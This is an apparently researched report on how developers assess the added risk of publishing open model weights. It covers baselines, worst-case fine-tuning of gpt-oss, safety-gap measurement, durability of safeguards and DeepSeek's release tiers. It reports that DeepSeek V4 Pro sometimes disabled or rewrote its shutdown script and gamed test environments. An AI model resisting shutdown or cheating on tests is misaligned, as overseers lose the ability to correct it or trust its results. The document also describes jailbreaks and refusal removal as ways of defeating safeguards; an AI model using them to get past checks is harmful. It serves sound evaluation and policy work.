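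All three results are correct, but each compares the candidate with a different baseline. The candidate adds 14 points over having no AI model and 3 points over the models that people can already download. The baseline in the last row is a service that people can already use but not download, and a developer could cite that result to claim that the release's added risk is below zero.

That claim would be misleading, because publishing a slightly weaker model does not make anyone safer while the closed service remains available. The 35% may also be too high a baseline. If the service's filters and account bans cut malicious users' success to 24%, the candidate would add 10 points for those users. A fair comparison therefore leaves the closed service's safeguards on and removes the candidate's refusals, as an attacker would. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed services' safeguards often fail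 too, so testers should measure them instead of assuming they work.

A provider can also withdraw a closed service. If it found a problem and did so a month later, the best remaining alternative would be the 31% model, but the candidate would still be in circulation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this difference as a reason not to judge a model only against other available models.

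An increase can look large or small depending on whether it is stated in relative or absolute terms. Going from 20% to 34% is a rise of 14 percentage points, or 70%, while going from 31% to 34% is a rise of 3 points, or about 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Risk also depends on how many people attempt the task. If ten people a year attempt it, 3 extra points mean about one more success every three years. If 10,000 people attempt it, they mean 300 more each year. An easily available model may also increase the number who try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore breaks a scenario into separate quantities. It first estimates what each would be without AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and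 expert review, and then adds the effect of a model.

How much risk a release seems to add can depend on the baseline. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Compared with those open-weight models, the release seemed to add very little risk. But the best models in the test also scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the added risk might have seemed much larger if the baseline had been an untrained person using a search engine.

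Developers often don't specify which comparison they mean. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of safety policies, found that developers were inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. Williams and colleagues report that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

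The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues say this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, since models have different strengths.

The reasoning fails for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more patients as more clinics adopt it, even if a competitor's chatbot is just as bad.

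### Many small increases

Now suppose that after the candidate comes out, other developers publish three more models in turn, each 3 points better than the last.

| | Success | Added to the best open model | Added to web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the releases | 31% | | 11 points |
| First release | 34% | 3 points | 14 points |
| Second release | 37% | 3 points | 17 points |
| Third release | 40% | 3 points | 20 points |
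| Fourth release | 43% | 3 points | 23 points |

If every developer's rule allows an increase of up to 5 points over the best open model, all four releases pass, but together they raise the number of successes per thousand attempts from 310 to 430. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, warns that small increases can compound into a large total even when each release seems acceptable.

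Marginal risk can be small because the total risk is so large. A discussion under the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* uses the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% risk. If this means an 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 96%, so that developer can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The post's author objects that marginal risk has become an institutional excuse for taking unacceptable risks.

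One reply is to fix the baseline. A developer could compare every new model with the technology of 2023, or with web search alone. In the example, a limit of 15 points above web search would allow the first release and stop the second. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a fixed standard can hold back the developers who follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It may also achieve little with open weights, because once somebody has published a model with a 37% success rate, withholding a similar one protects hardly anyone.

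A developer therefore needs both numbers. The fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has become too high, and the moving one shows whether withholding this particular model would help. Sometimes the total will be too high even though withholding the model would make no difference. No single developer can solve that problem, so *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* advises developers to state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

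Another reply, from Tse and colleagues, is that developers should regularly check whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should be willing to release. This matters for their own framework, which decides how closely to examine a model by comparing it with the best closed models. Models that exceed those get the most intensive examination, and models well below them get a much lighter one. As the best closed models improve, a model that qualifies for light examination may be more dangerous than one that needed intensive tests a year earlier. The framework's red lines don't move as closed models improve.

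### How openness can lower risk

So far the calculation has counted only what a release gives to attackers. Openness may also reduce risk, for three main reasons.

Publishing the weights lets more people examine the model. Independent researchers can look for flaws and check the developer's claims, and security testers can attack the model with the same tools that criminals would use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this makes people more likely to find harmful flaws but doesn't guarantee that they will. Malicious actors can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

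Defenders can run the model themselves. A hospital under attack can use it to analyse network records and adapt it to the hospital's own systems. NTIA's examples include Security-BERT, an intrusion-detection tool built from an open model. However, NTIA notes that many developers do their most effective work on cyber defence internally.

Finally, open weights reduce dependence on a few firms, any of which might fail or cut off a customer. Relying on the same technology can also expose many users to the same flaw. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that put a huge number of computers at risk because their processors shared the same weaknesses. Open models are easier to modify, so their users are less likely to share every flaw. But NTIA acknowledges that a very popular open model could also become a common weakness.

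How much these benefits count depends on how capable the model is. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but the original sentence is about models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous". Their framework is for models near the frontier, where that condition may not hold.

### Can defenders keep up?

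The main objection is that attackers may adapt faster than defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix all of them, often on old machines that can't be switched off for long. Tse and colleagues accept that openness lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than open models become more capable and attackers gain access to them.

In cyber defence, the lag of four to seven months that AISI estimated in July 2026 gives defenders some time to fix flaws. This supports giving them early access to closed models more than it supports publishing weights. Open weights mainly help defenders who never get early access, such as small firms, public hospitals and organisations in poorer countries. But they receive the model on the same day as attackers, and a hospital that takes months to install a security update gains little from finding the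 flaw faster.

There is little evidence about whether attackers or defenders win in practice when both have the same model. AISI's July network tests had no active defenders, so they measure only how well models attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. It describes some protections as fairly mature, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, but reports little concrete evidence that such measures work against harms from AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats the added risk of open models compared with closed ones as unsettled.

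The case for openness as a defence is weaker in biology. Vaccines, stockpiles and the screening of DNA orders depend on institutions and money, which a downloadable model does not supply. Attackers also face the physical difficulty of producing and handling the material. In 2024, NTIA stated that no current model gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did. The laboratory test OpenAI ran a year later suggests this judgement needs updating, although answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. For sexual images of real people, openness has hardly any defensive benefit to offset the harm, because a victim gains nothing from having the model that made the picture.

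A developer can't publish a model's weights for cyber defence alone. Anyone who wants help with biology can download the same file, so a benefit in one domain does not make the release safe in another.

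## How is a model tested before its weights are published?

Once a model's weights are published, other people can make their own versions of it. Some will run it without filters, some will train away its refusals, and a few may train it to be better at something dangerous. The developer therefore needs to assess the range of versions that people could make, not only the version its own customers use, which is the safest because its filters are running and its refusals are intact.

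Nobody can test every possible derivative, so testers remove safeguards in stages and, in the most thorough tests, build a dangerous derivative themselves. This practice is recent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found no sign in what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about safety that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed, though they may have run such tests without publishing them.

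### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What testers remove | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As served | Nothing | How the model treats the developer's own customers | How a downloaded copy behaves |
| Without service-level safeguards | Filters and monitors on the developer's servers | How a downloaded copy behaves if nobody changes it | What the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals |
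| Worst-case testing by fine-tuning | Filters and refusals; testers then train the model to be good at a harmful task | Roughly how far a skilled adapter could get on a given budget | The true maximum, or how likely anyone is to try |

Refusals make test scores hard to interpret because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. A model that gets 0% on questions about biological weapons may lack the knowledge to answer them, or it may have extensive knowledge and refuse. The difference matters little for a hosted service as long as the refusals hold, but it matters a lot for a downloadable model because an adapter can remove them.

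Worst-case testing avoids this problem, but the result depends on the testers' skill, data and budget, so someone with better data might get more out of the model. The software around a model also keeps improving after release, so the same weights may be able to do more a year later. A worst-case score can therefore underestimate the model's maximum capability.

Testers also learn little about accidents by training a model for harm. They would learn nothing this way about the clinic's chatbot, which lost its safety training unintentionally. To study accidents, testers can fine-tune the model on harmless data and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. The free software toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues includes harmless training examples for this purpose.

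OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets a standard of testing a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make to the model. What counts as reasonable or feasible depends on the attacker, so testers should define a threat actor profile first.

### Without the filters: DeepSeek V4 Pro

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's main model, with and without additional guardrails, which shows how much difference the filters make. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report. Sixteen measure what the model can do, thirteen how it tends to behave, and seven how well its safeguards withstand attack. Concordia AI also compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed the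 fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome.

In all five risk areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thinks it may help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences when they lack the knowledge to do so themselves.

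The model's safeguards were much less reassuring. It was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with its guardrails on, but broke safety rules far more often without them. Concordia AI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and adapted them to the model's responses. These attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to them by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

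The shutdown figures, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, come from the same assessment. The difference is more informative than either figure alone, provided the model recognised the test about equally often in both conditions. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), from October, also reports that a Chinese AI safety group found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier versions but still able to disable software meant to shut it down.

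Concordia AI's auditors also checked the logs for other distortions and found that the model sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Such cheating can inflate a capability score, though few of these attempts produced an exact shortcut to the answer.

This assessment has two limits as a guide to release. First, Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not alter its weights, so "without guardrails" describes an unfiltered copy that nobody has fine-tuned. A determined adapter could produce something worse. Second, DeepSeek launched the model on 13 August and Concordia AI published its results on 26 November, so they could inform adapters and later releases but came too late for this one. Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests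 whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

DeepSeek has since promised to test earlier. Before any open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews's description of its December policy, it will remove a model's external guardrails and retest the model in all four of the company's risk domains. This would show DeepSeek how an unmodified download behaves. But the only guardrails the article mentions are the filters on DeepSeek's servers, and a test that leaves the trained refusals in place can still miss knowledge that those refusals hide.

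### The worst case: gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the first large worst-case test in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger of the model's two versions, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

According to the model card, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High" and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating a known biological threat.

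Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. To simulate the attack, the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers could have matched at the time.

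The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate for these requests fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general tests. They then made two specialised versions, one trained on biology with access to a web browser and the other trained on hacking exercises.

For comparison, they chose three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from it through jailbreaks.

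| Biology test | What it measures | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers often leave out | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and human experts; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3; above the estimate for human experts; no clear difference from the three open-weight models |
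| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments | Below o3; clearly above the open-weight models |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists with doctorates wrote questions from protocols they had used themselves and that could not be found online, so a model could not score well by remembering a published answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, also ran four tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

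The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge and the 1.2-point deficit that Zhang reports are too small to mean much, because some of these tests have margins of error several points wide.

The Gryphon test shows most clearly why fine-tuning was necessary. The released model scored zero because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above the estimate for human experts of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have reported the safest possible result for a model that could answer many of the questions.

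The results for hacking were different. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles kept out of the training, the model improved slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded even once without hints.

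Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's performance on the hacking tasks. The original model never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove, and a browser rarely helped. The model mostly failed in more general ways, by wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Extra hacking practice did little to correct these failures because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on that kind of work.

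An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Somebody looking for flaws in public code on their own machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after this fine-tuning. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

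### How far to trust the gpt-oss result

The study has errors in both directions. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which makes the release appear to add more risk than it does. The result again depends on the choice of baseline. A fair comparison would use the worst-case fine-tuned version of each model, but it would cost several times as much.

However, the researchers may have missed some of what the model could do. Their training sets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, although other work had shown that more elaborate ones help. Nobody tried to make a biological weapon. Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins that measure steps a weapon maker would find difficult.

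OpenAI did not test self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it judged that the model was far from the High level and that a little fine-tuning wouldn't change this. It also ran most of the tests itself on a model it wanted to release, although it brought in SecureBio and published an outline of its method, including the weaknesses.

The hacking result is the most outdated. In August 2025, no version of gpt-oss could get through a simulated network. AISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much open-weight models have improved since then. The method still works, but developers can't apply the 2025 conclusion to newer models. Wallace and colleagues expected this and warned that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

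### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measure the safety gap, which they define as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

Ideally, testers would put realistic dangerous requests to both versions and have experts grade the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiply two things that are easier to measure:

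effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions. The questions are harmless in themselves, but answering them requires knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model tries to answer. The researchers wrote a separate set of 1,111 such requests, without answers, with the help of another model.

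Here is an invented example with a small and a large model that refuse equally often.

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% |
| Compliance with safeguards | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance without safeguards | 90% | 90% |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 4% | 8% |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 36% | 72% |
| Safety gap | 32 points | 64 points |

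The two models are only four points apart with their safeguards on, but 36 points apart without them. The gap grows because the larger model has more knowledge for the same refusals to conceal.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern when they tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' effective dangerous capabilities, and the gap between the guarded and unguarded versions widened as the models got bigger. A test of the guarded version therefore becomes more misleading as models improve.

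The measure is rough. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing but always complies would still score about 25%. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on the harmful requests as on the harmless questions. The largest model in the study is small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about seven times as many parameters, and newer tests are needed to show whether the gap keeps growing at that size.

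Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the gap before training begins, when the developer can still change the training data and the model's design.

### How durable are the safeguards?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account, so a developer has to judge how much each safeguard reduces risk. A filter on the developer's own servers helps as long as the developer keeps it running and attackers fail to get around it, but a safeguard in published weights stops helping once someone removes it.

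Suppose a skilled adapter can remove a model's refusals in one afternoon. The refusals still stop people who would never bother to remove them, and they protect ordinary users from some bad answers. They do not stop a professional team, or anyone who downloads that team's version. A developer that subtracts the full effect of refusals from its risk estimate will therefore greatly underestimate the residual risk. It could reasonably subtract much more of that effect if removal took months and a large budget.

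In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a way to make refusals and restrictions on weapons knowledge survive later fine-tuning. They described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered.

Later the same year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary, they found that small changes in fine-tuning settings could be enough to remove safeguards that were supposed to resist fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues concluded that durability is very hard to test and that a test can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

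Their criticism applies to any developer's claim that its safeguards resist tampering. A durability test shows that certain attacks failed with the settings and budget tested. An attacker with a copy of the weights can choose other settings and keep trying in private, and needs to succeed only once. To make the claim useful, a developer would need to name the attacks and the budget, so that readers can judge which attackers the safeguard would stop.

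Unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge, has similar problems. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning restored the "unlearned" abilities. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that critics of both unlearning and tamper-resistant designs say these methods weaken useful abilities or that people can get around them.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, private incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models are limited. Customers rarely pay more for a model that is harder to misuse, and a safeguard that reduces performance may drive them to a competitor.

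### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model may be safer if it is never trained on dangerous material, because an adapter then has to add new knowledge instead of uncovering knowledge the model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

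The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as durable as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still read and use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering training data. It had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities that was trained without such cuts to its biology data. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it didn't.

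The two results are compatible. Halving a dataset may leave enough for a model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the relevant material. The tests also differed, and a larger model may work out from general biology what a small one would have to read. Developers therefore need to measure the effect of their own filters, because filtering can provide a durable safeguard or almost none.

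More recently, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal therefore lowered the score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 points, about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, and left it 48 points ahead. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests.

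Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Hacking relies largely on ordinary programming and the ability to work through a long task, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. This fits the results for gpt-oss, whose failures in hacking had little to do with hacking itself. Specialised knowledge seems to matter more for biological weapons, so a filter has more to remove.

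The 81% score is also limited to the model as Moonshot published it. Someone could train the model further on the missing material, so a worst-case test would have to measure how much of the 9.5 points this training would recover.

### How much testing is enough?

A test like OpenAI's needs specialists, good data and a lot of computing power. Large companies can run one for a major release, but a university publishing a small model for a neglected language probably can't, and the test would be unlikely to find anything.

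Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that testing should fit the risks of open release. Developers mostly inherited their testing methods from closed models, and these methods do not account for risk factors that come with publishing the weights. The researchers reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met all four of their evaluation approaches (PE1 to PE4), while most met none.

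There is a good argument for holding an open release to a higher standard than a hosted one, because a developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

European lawyers use the principle of proportionality both to justify burdens and to limit them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies it to the model evaluations that EU law requires. On this view, a regulator should ask for a test only if it is informative enough to be worth doing, and should prefer the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. Nobody can yet compare tests this way reliably, so the article recommends that researchers record how effective and how burdensome each of their evaluations is.

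The two ideas conflict less than they seem to. Neither supports testing a model only with its filters on, which is cheap but doesn't show the worst case, and neither requires a million-dollar exercise for every small model. They leave open how close a cheaper test could come to the worst-case result.

In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding a web browser, and relatively little came from the rest of the training. In hacking, the full procedure barely changed the score. For that model, a tester who had only removed the refusals and supplied good tools would have come close to the worst case in both domains.

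This suggests that a developer could start with the unfiltered model, then remove its refusals and give it tools, and pay for specialised fine-tuning only if the scores come near a level that would affect the release. The main danger is stopping too early, because one study of one model can't establish how much fine-tuning adds in general. A model that has had less training than gpt-oss may gain more from it. The developer should therefore skip fine-tuning only if the scores are well below that level, and even further below it for a large model, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that safeguards hide the most capability in large models.

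## How do risk categories decide whether weights are published?

A worst-case test can show what people could do with a published model, but the developer still has to decide whether that is acceptable. It helps to write the rule for this decision before running the test, because by the time the results arrive, the developer has spent a lot of money on the model and, if they want to release it, can find almost any score tolerable.

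### From category to decision

A complete rule has five parts. The table shows what they might look like for hacking.

| Part of the rule | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Risk domain | Cyberattack |
| Indicator: what testers measure | How far the model gets through a simulated company network with its refusals removed |
| Threshold: the level that changes what happens next | As far as the best model that people can already download |
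| Required measure | Further analysis, stronger safeguards and a staged release |
| Approving body | A committee with the power to refuse |

The rule may not work if a part is missing. "Cyberattack" only names a risk unless there is an indicator to assess it by, and crossing the threshold has no effect if the rule doesn't require a measure in response.

Policies differ most in their thresholds. A relative threshold depends on what other models can do, while an absolute one depends on how much harm is acceptable. DeepSeek sorts its models by relative thresholds and then checks the more capable ones against absolute red lines. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI starts from absolute red lines.

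### DeepSeek's three tiers

In its policy summary of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek again commits to publishing weights. According to ChinaTechNews, the company treats the main question as which release channel and conditions suit each model. DeepSeek releases models through two channels, a hosted service (its website and API) and public download. Each channel needs its own approval, so a model cleared for the website may still not qualify for download.

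DeepSeek evaluates each model in its four risk domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Zhao (赵, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, writes that the evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The last answer may differ between the hosted service and the published weights, even though the weights are identical, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers protect only the hosted service.

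A model's inclinations matter most for loss of control. Zhao reports that DeepSeek defines this domain to include deceiving people, resisting changes to set goals, seeking power, and building or improving AI systems autonomously. For most of these behaviors, a model that is capable of one but never tries it is much less worrying than a model that tries it often.

DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each domain by comparing it with two reference groups: the strongest models that anyone can download, and the leading closed models, which people can use only through a service.

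| Tier | Model's level in the domain | What publishing the weights requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis and three further conditions |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records |

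*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026) gives the three conditions for releasing an L2 model. DeepSeek has to apply its safeguards strictly and prefer those that keep working after release. It has to test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release. Finally, its ethics committee has to approve the release explicitly. The duty to "consider" a staged release is weak, since DeepSeek could decide against one and still comply.

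Every model that DeepSeek intends to publish has to go through the test without guardrails, not just those at L2, according to Liu and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

At L3, DeepSeek keeps a model's weights private unless a red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the model's residual risk and an outcome the company treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek can still offer an L3 model as a hosted service if it approves that separately.

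### What DeepSeek records, and who approves

According to Cheng, DeepSeek records five things for each harm it identifies: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain these judgements are and why, how much the release adds, and how much the release contributes to the cumulative risk. A developer needs to compare a release both with the models already available and with a fixed starting point, and the last two items cover these comparisons.

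If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with the release. According to Phoenix Tech, a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek's options then include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, and removing the dangerous capability.

Safeguards are harder to choose for public weights. Cheng describes three layers of protection at DeepSeek. The company screens its training data and trains the model to behave safely, runs filters on its servers, and, for open releases, publishes documentation and sets licence terms that cover the four kinds of harm. The filters don't cover copies of the model run on other servers, and fine-tuning can undo much of the safety training.

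Licence terms are also a weak protection. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence allows nearly any use, so prohibitions would have to come from separate terms. Even explicit prohibitions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Few of the safeguards that DeepSeek is supposed to prefer would therefore stop a determined attacker yet. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising safeguard, at least in biology.

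DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee approves the publication of any weights at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu reports that the committee invites outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, the people who run the safety evaluations must be organisationally independent of those who manage releases.

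Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August model, V4 Pro 0813, had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight models in every area it tested. Under the December policy, that result would probably have put the model at L1 in all four domains, so DeepSeek could have published the weights without asking the committee. However, the model sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script, and jailbreaks sharply lowered its safety scores.

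Whether those failures could have raised the tier depends on whether DeepSeek compares capability or risk. Liu describes the tiers as a comparison of capability, so a tendency to resist shutdown would not count, but it might count under Cheng's description of L1 as a comparison of risk. DeepSeek would still have had to judge the residual risk acceptable, but without a red-line analysis.

### Four dimensions

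Tse and colleagues take their thresholds from Framework 2.0. Besides the red lines, these include yellow lines, early warnings that require a developer to strengthen its safeguards if its model crosses them. Tse and colleagues want a different margin of safety for open-weight models because a developer can do little after publishing the weights. They estimate this margin by considering four dimensions together.

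The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including the systems it connects to, the laws that apply and the people who supervise it. A company that hosts its model can keep much of this constant. Once the weights are public, the same model might run in a hospital, a bank and a private home, and the developer can't tell where it is running.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a flaw in the model or a technician's honest mistake. A company hosting the model can ban a suspicious customer, but anyone can download the weights once they are published.

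The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards. Tse and colleagues focus especially on bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm can happen. For example, a model may write excellent malware but be unable to navigate a company's network. If the attacker can't do this either, navigation is the bottleneck, and a small improvement in it matters more than a large improvement in writing malware. For an open-weight model, the developer has to count what someone with ample resources could get out of the weights by adapting them, as in a worst-case test.

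Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. It increases when, for example, DNA synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences or hospitals fix security flaws in their computers.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula and recommend judging the three dimensions together instead of testing each separately. The same capability can therefore be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another, and the limit on capability should usually be lower for open weights than for a hosted service, because the environment is less controlled and the threats are more numerous. The limit could rise again if many outsiders find and fix the problems.

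Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights become available to every society on the same day. If a developer judges resilience by a rich country with well-funded hospitals, it will underestimate the danger to a poor one. If it judges by the least prepared country in the world, it may never publish a capable model, depriving that country of a tool it could use and adapt cheaply. The framework offers no guidance on how to choose between these standards.

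### Three zones

The judgement puts the model in one of three zones, and the zone determines how the developer may release it.

| Zone | Residual risk | Release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, both for the original and for derivatives that people might make | Full publication of the weights, with documentation and ways to receive feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Staged or restricted: for example, vetted researchers only, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates a release of the weights |
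| Red | Unacceptable, because the model has crossed a red line | Suspended until the developer has evaluated the model again |

Open weights change risk management most in the yellow zone. In Framework 2.0, a developer manages yellow-zone risks by checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and watching where people deploy the model. The developer can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer. Tse and colleagues therefore rely more on what the developer does before release, such as filtering the training data, and on hosting platforms and others who handle the model afterwards. They also recommend a staged or restricted release for yellow-zone models.

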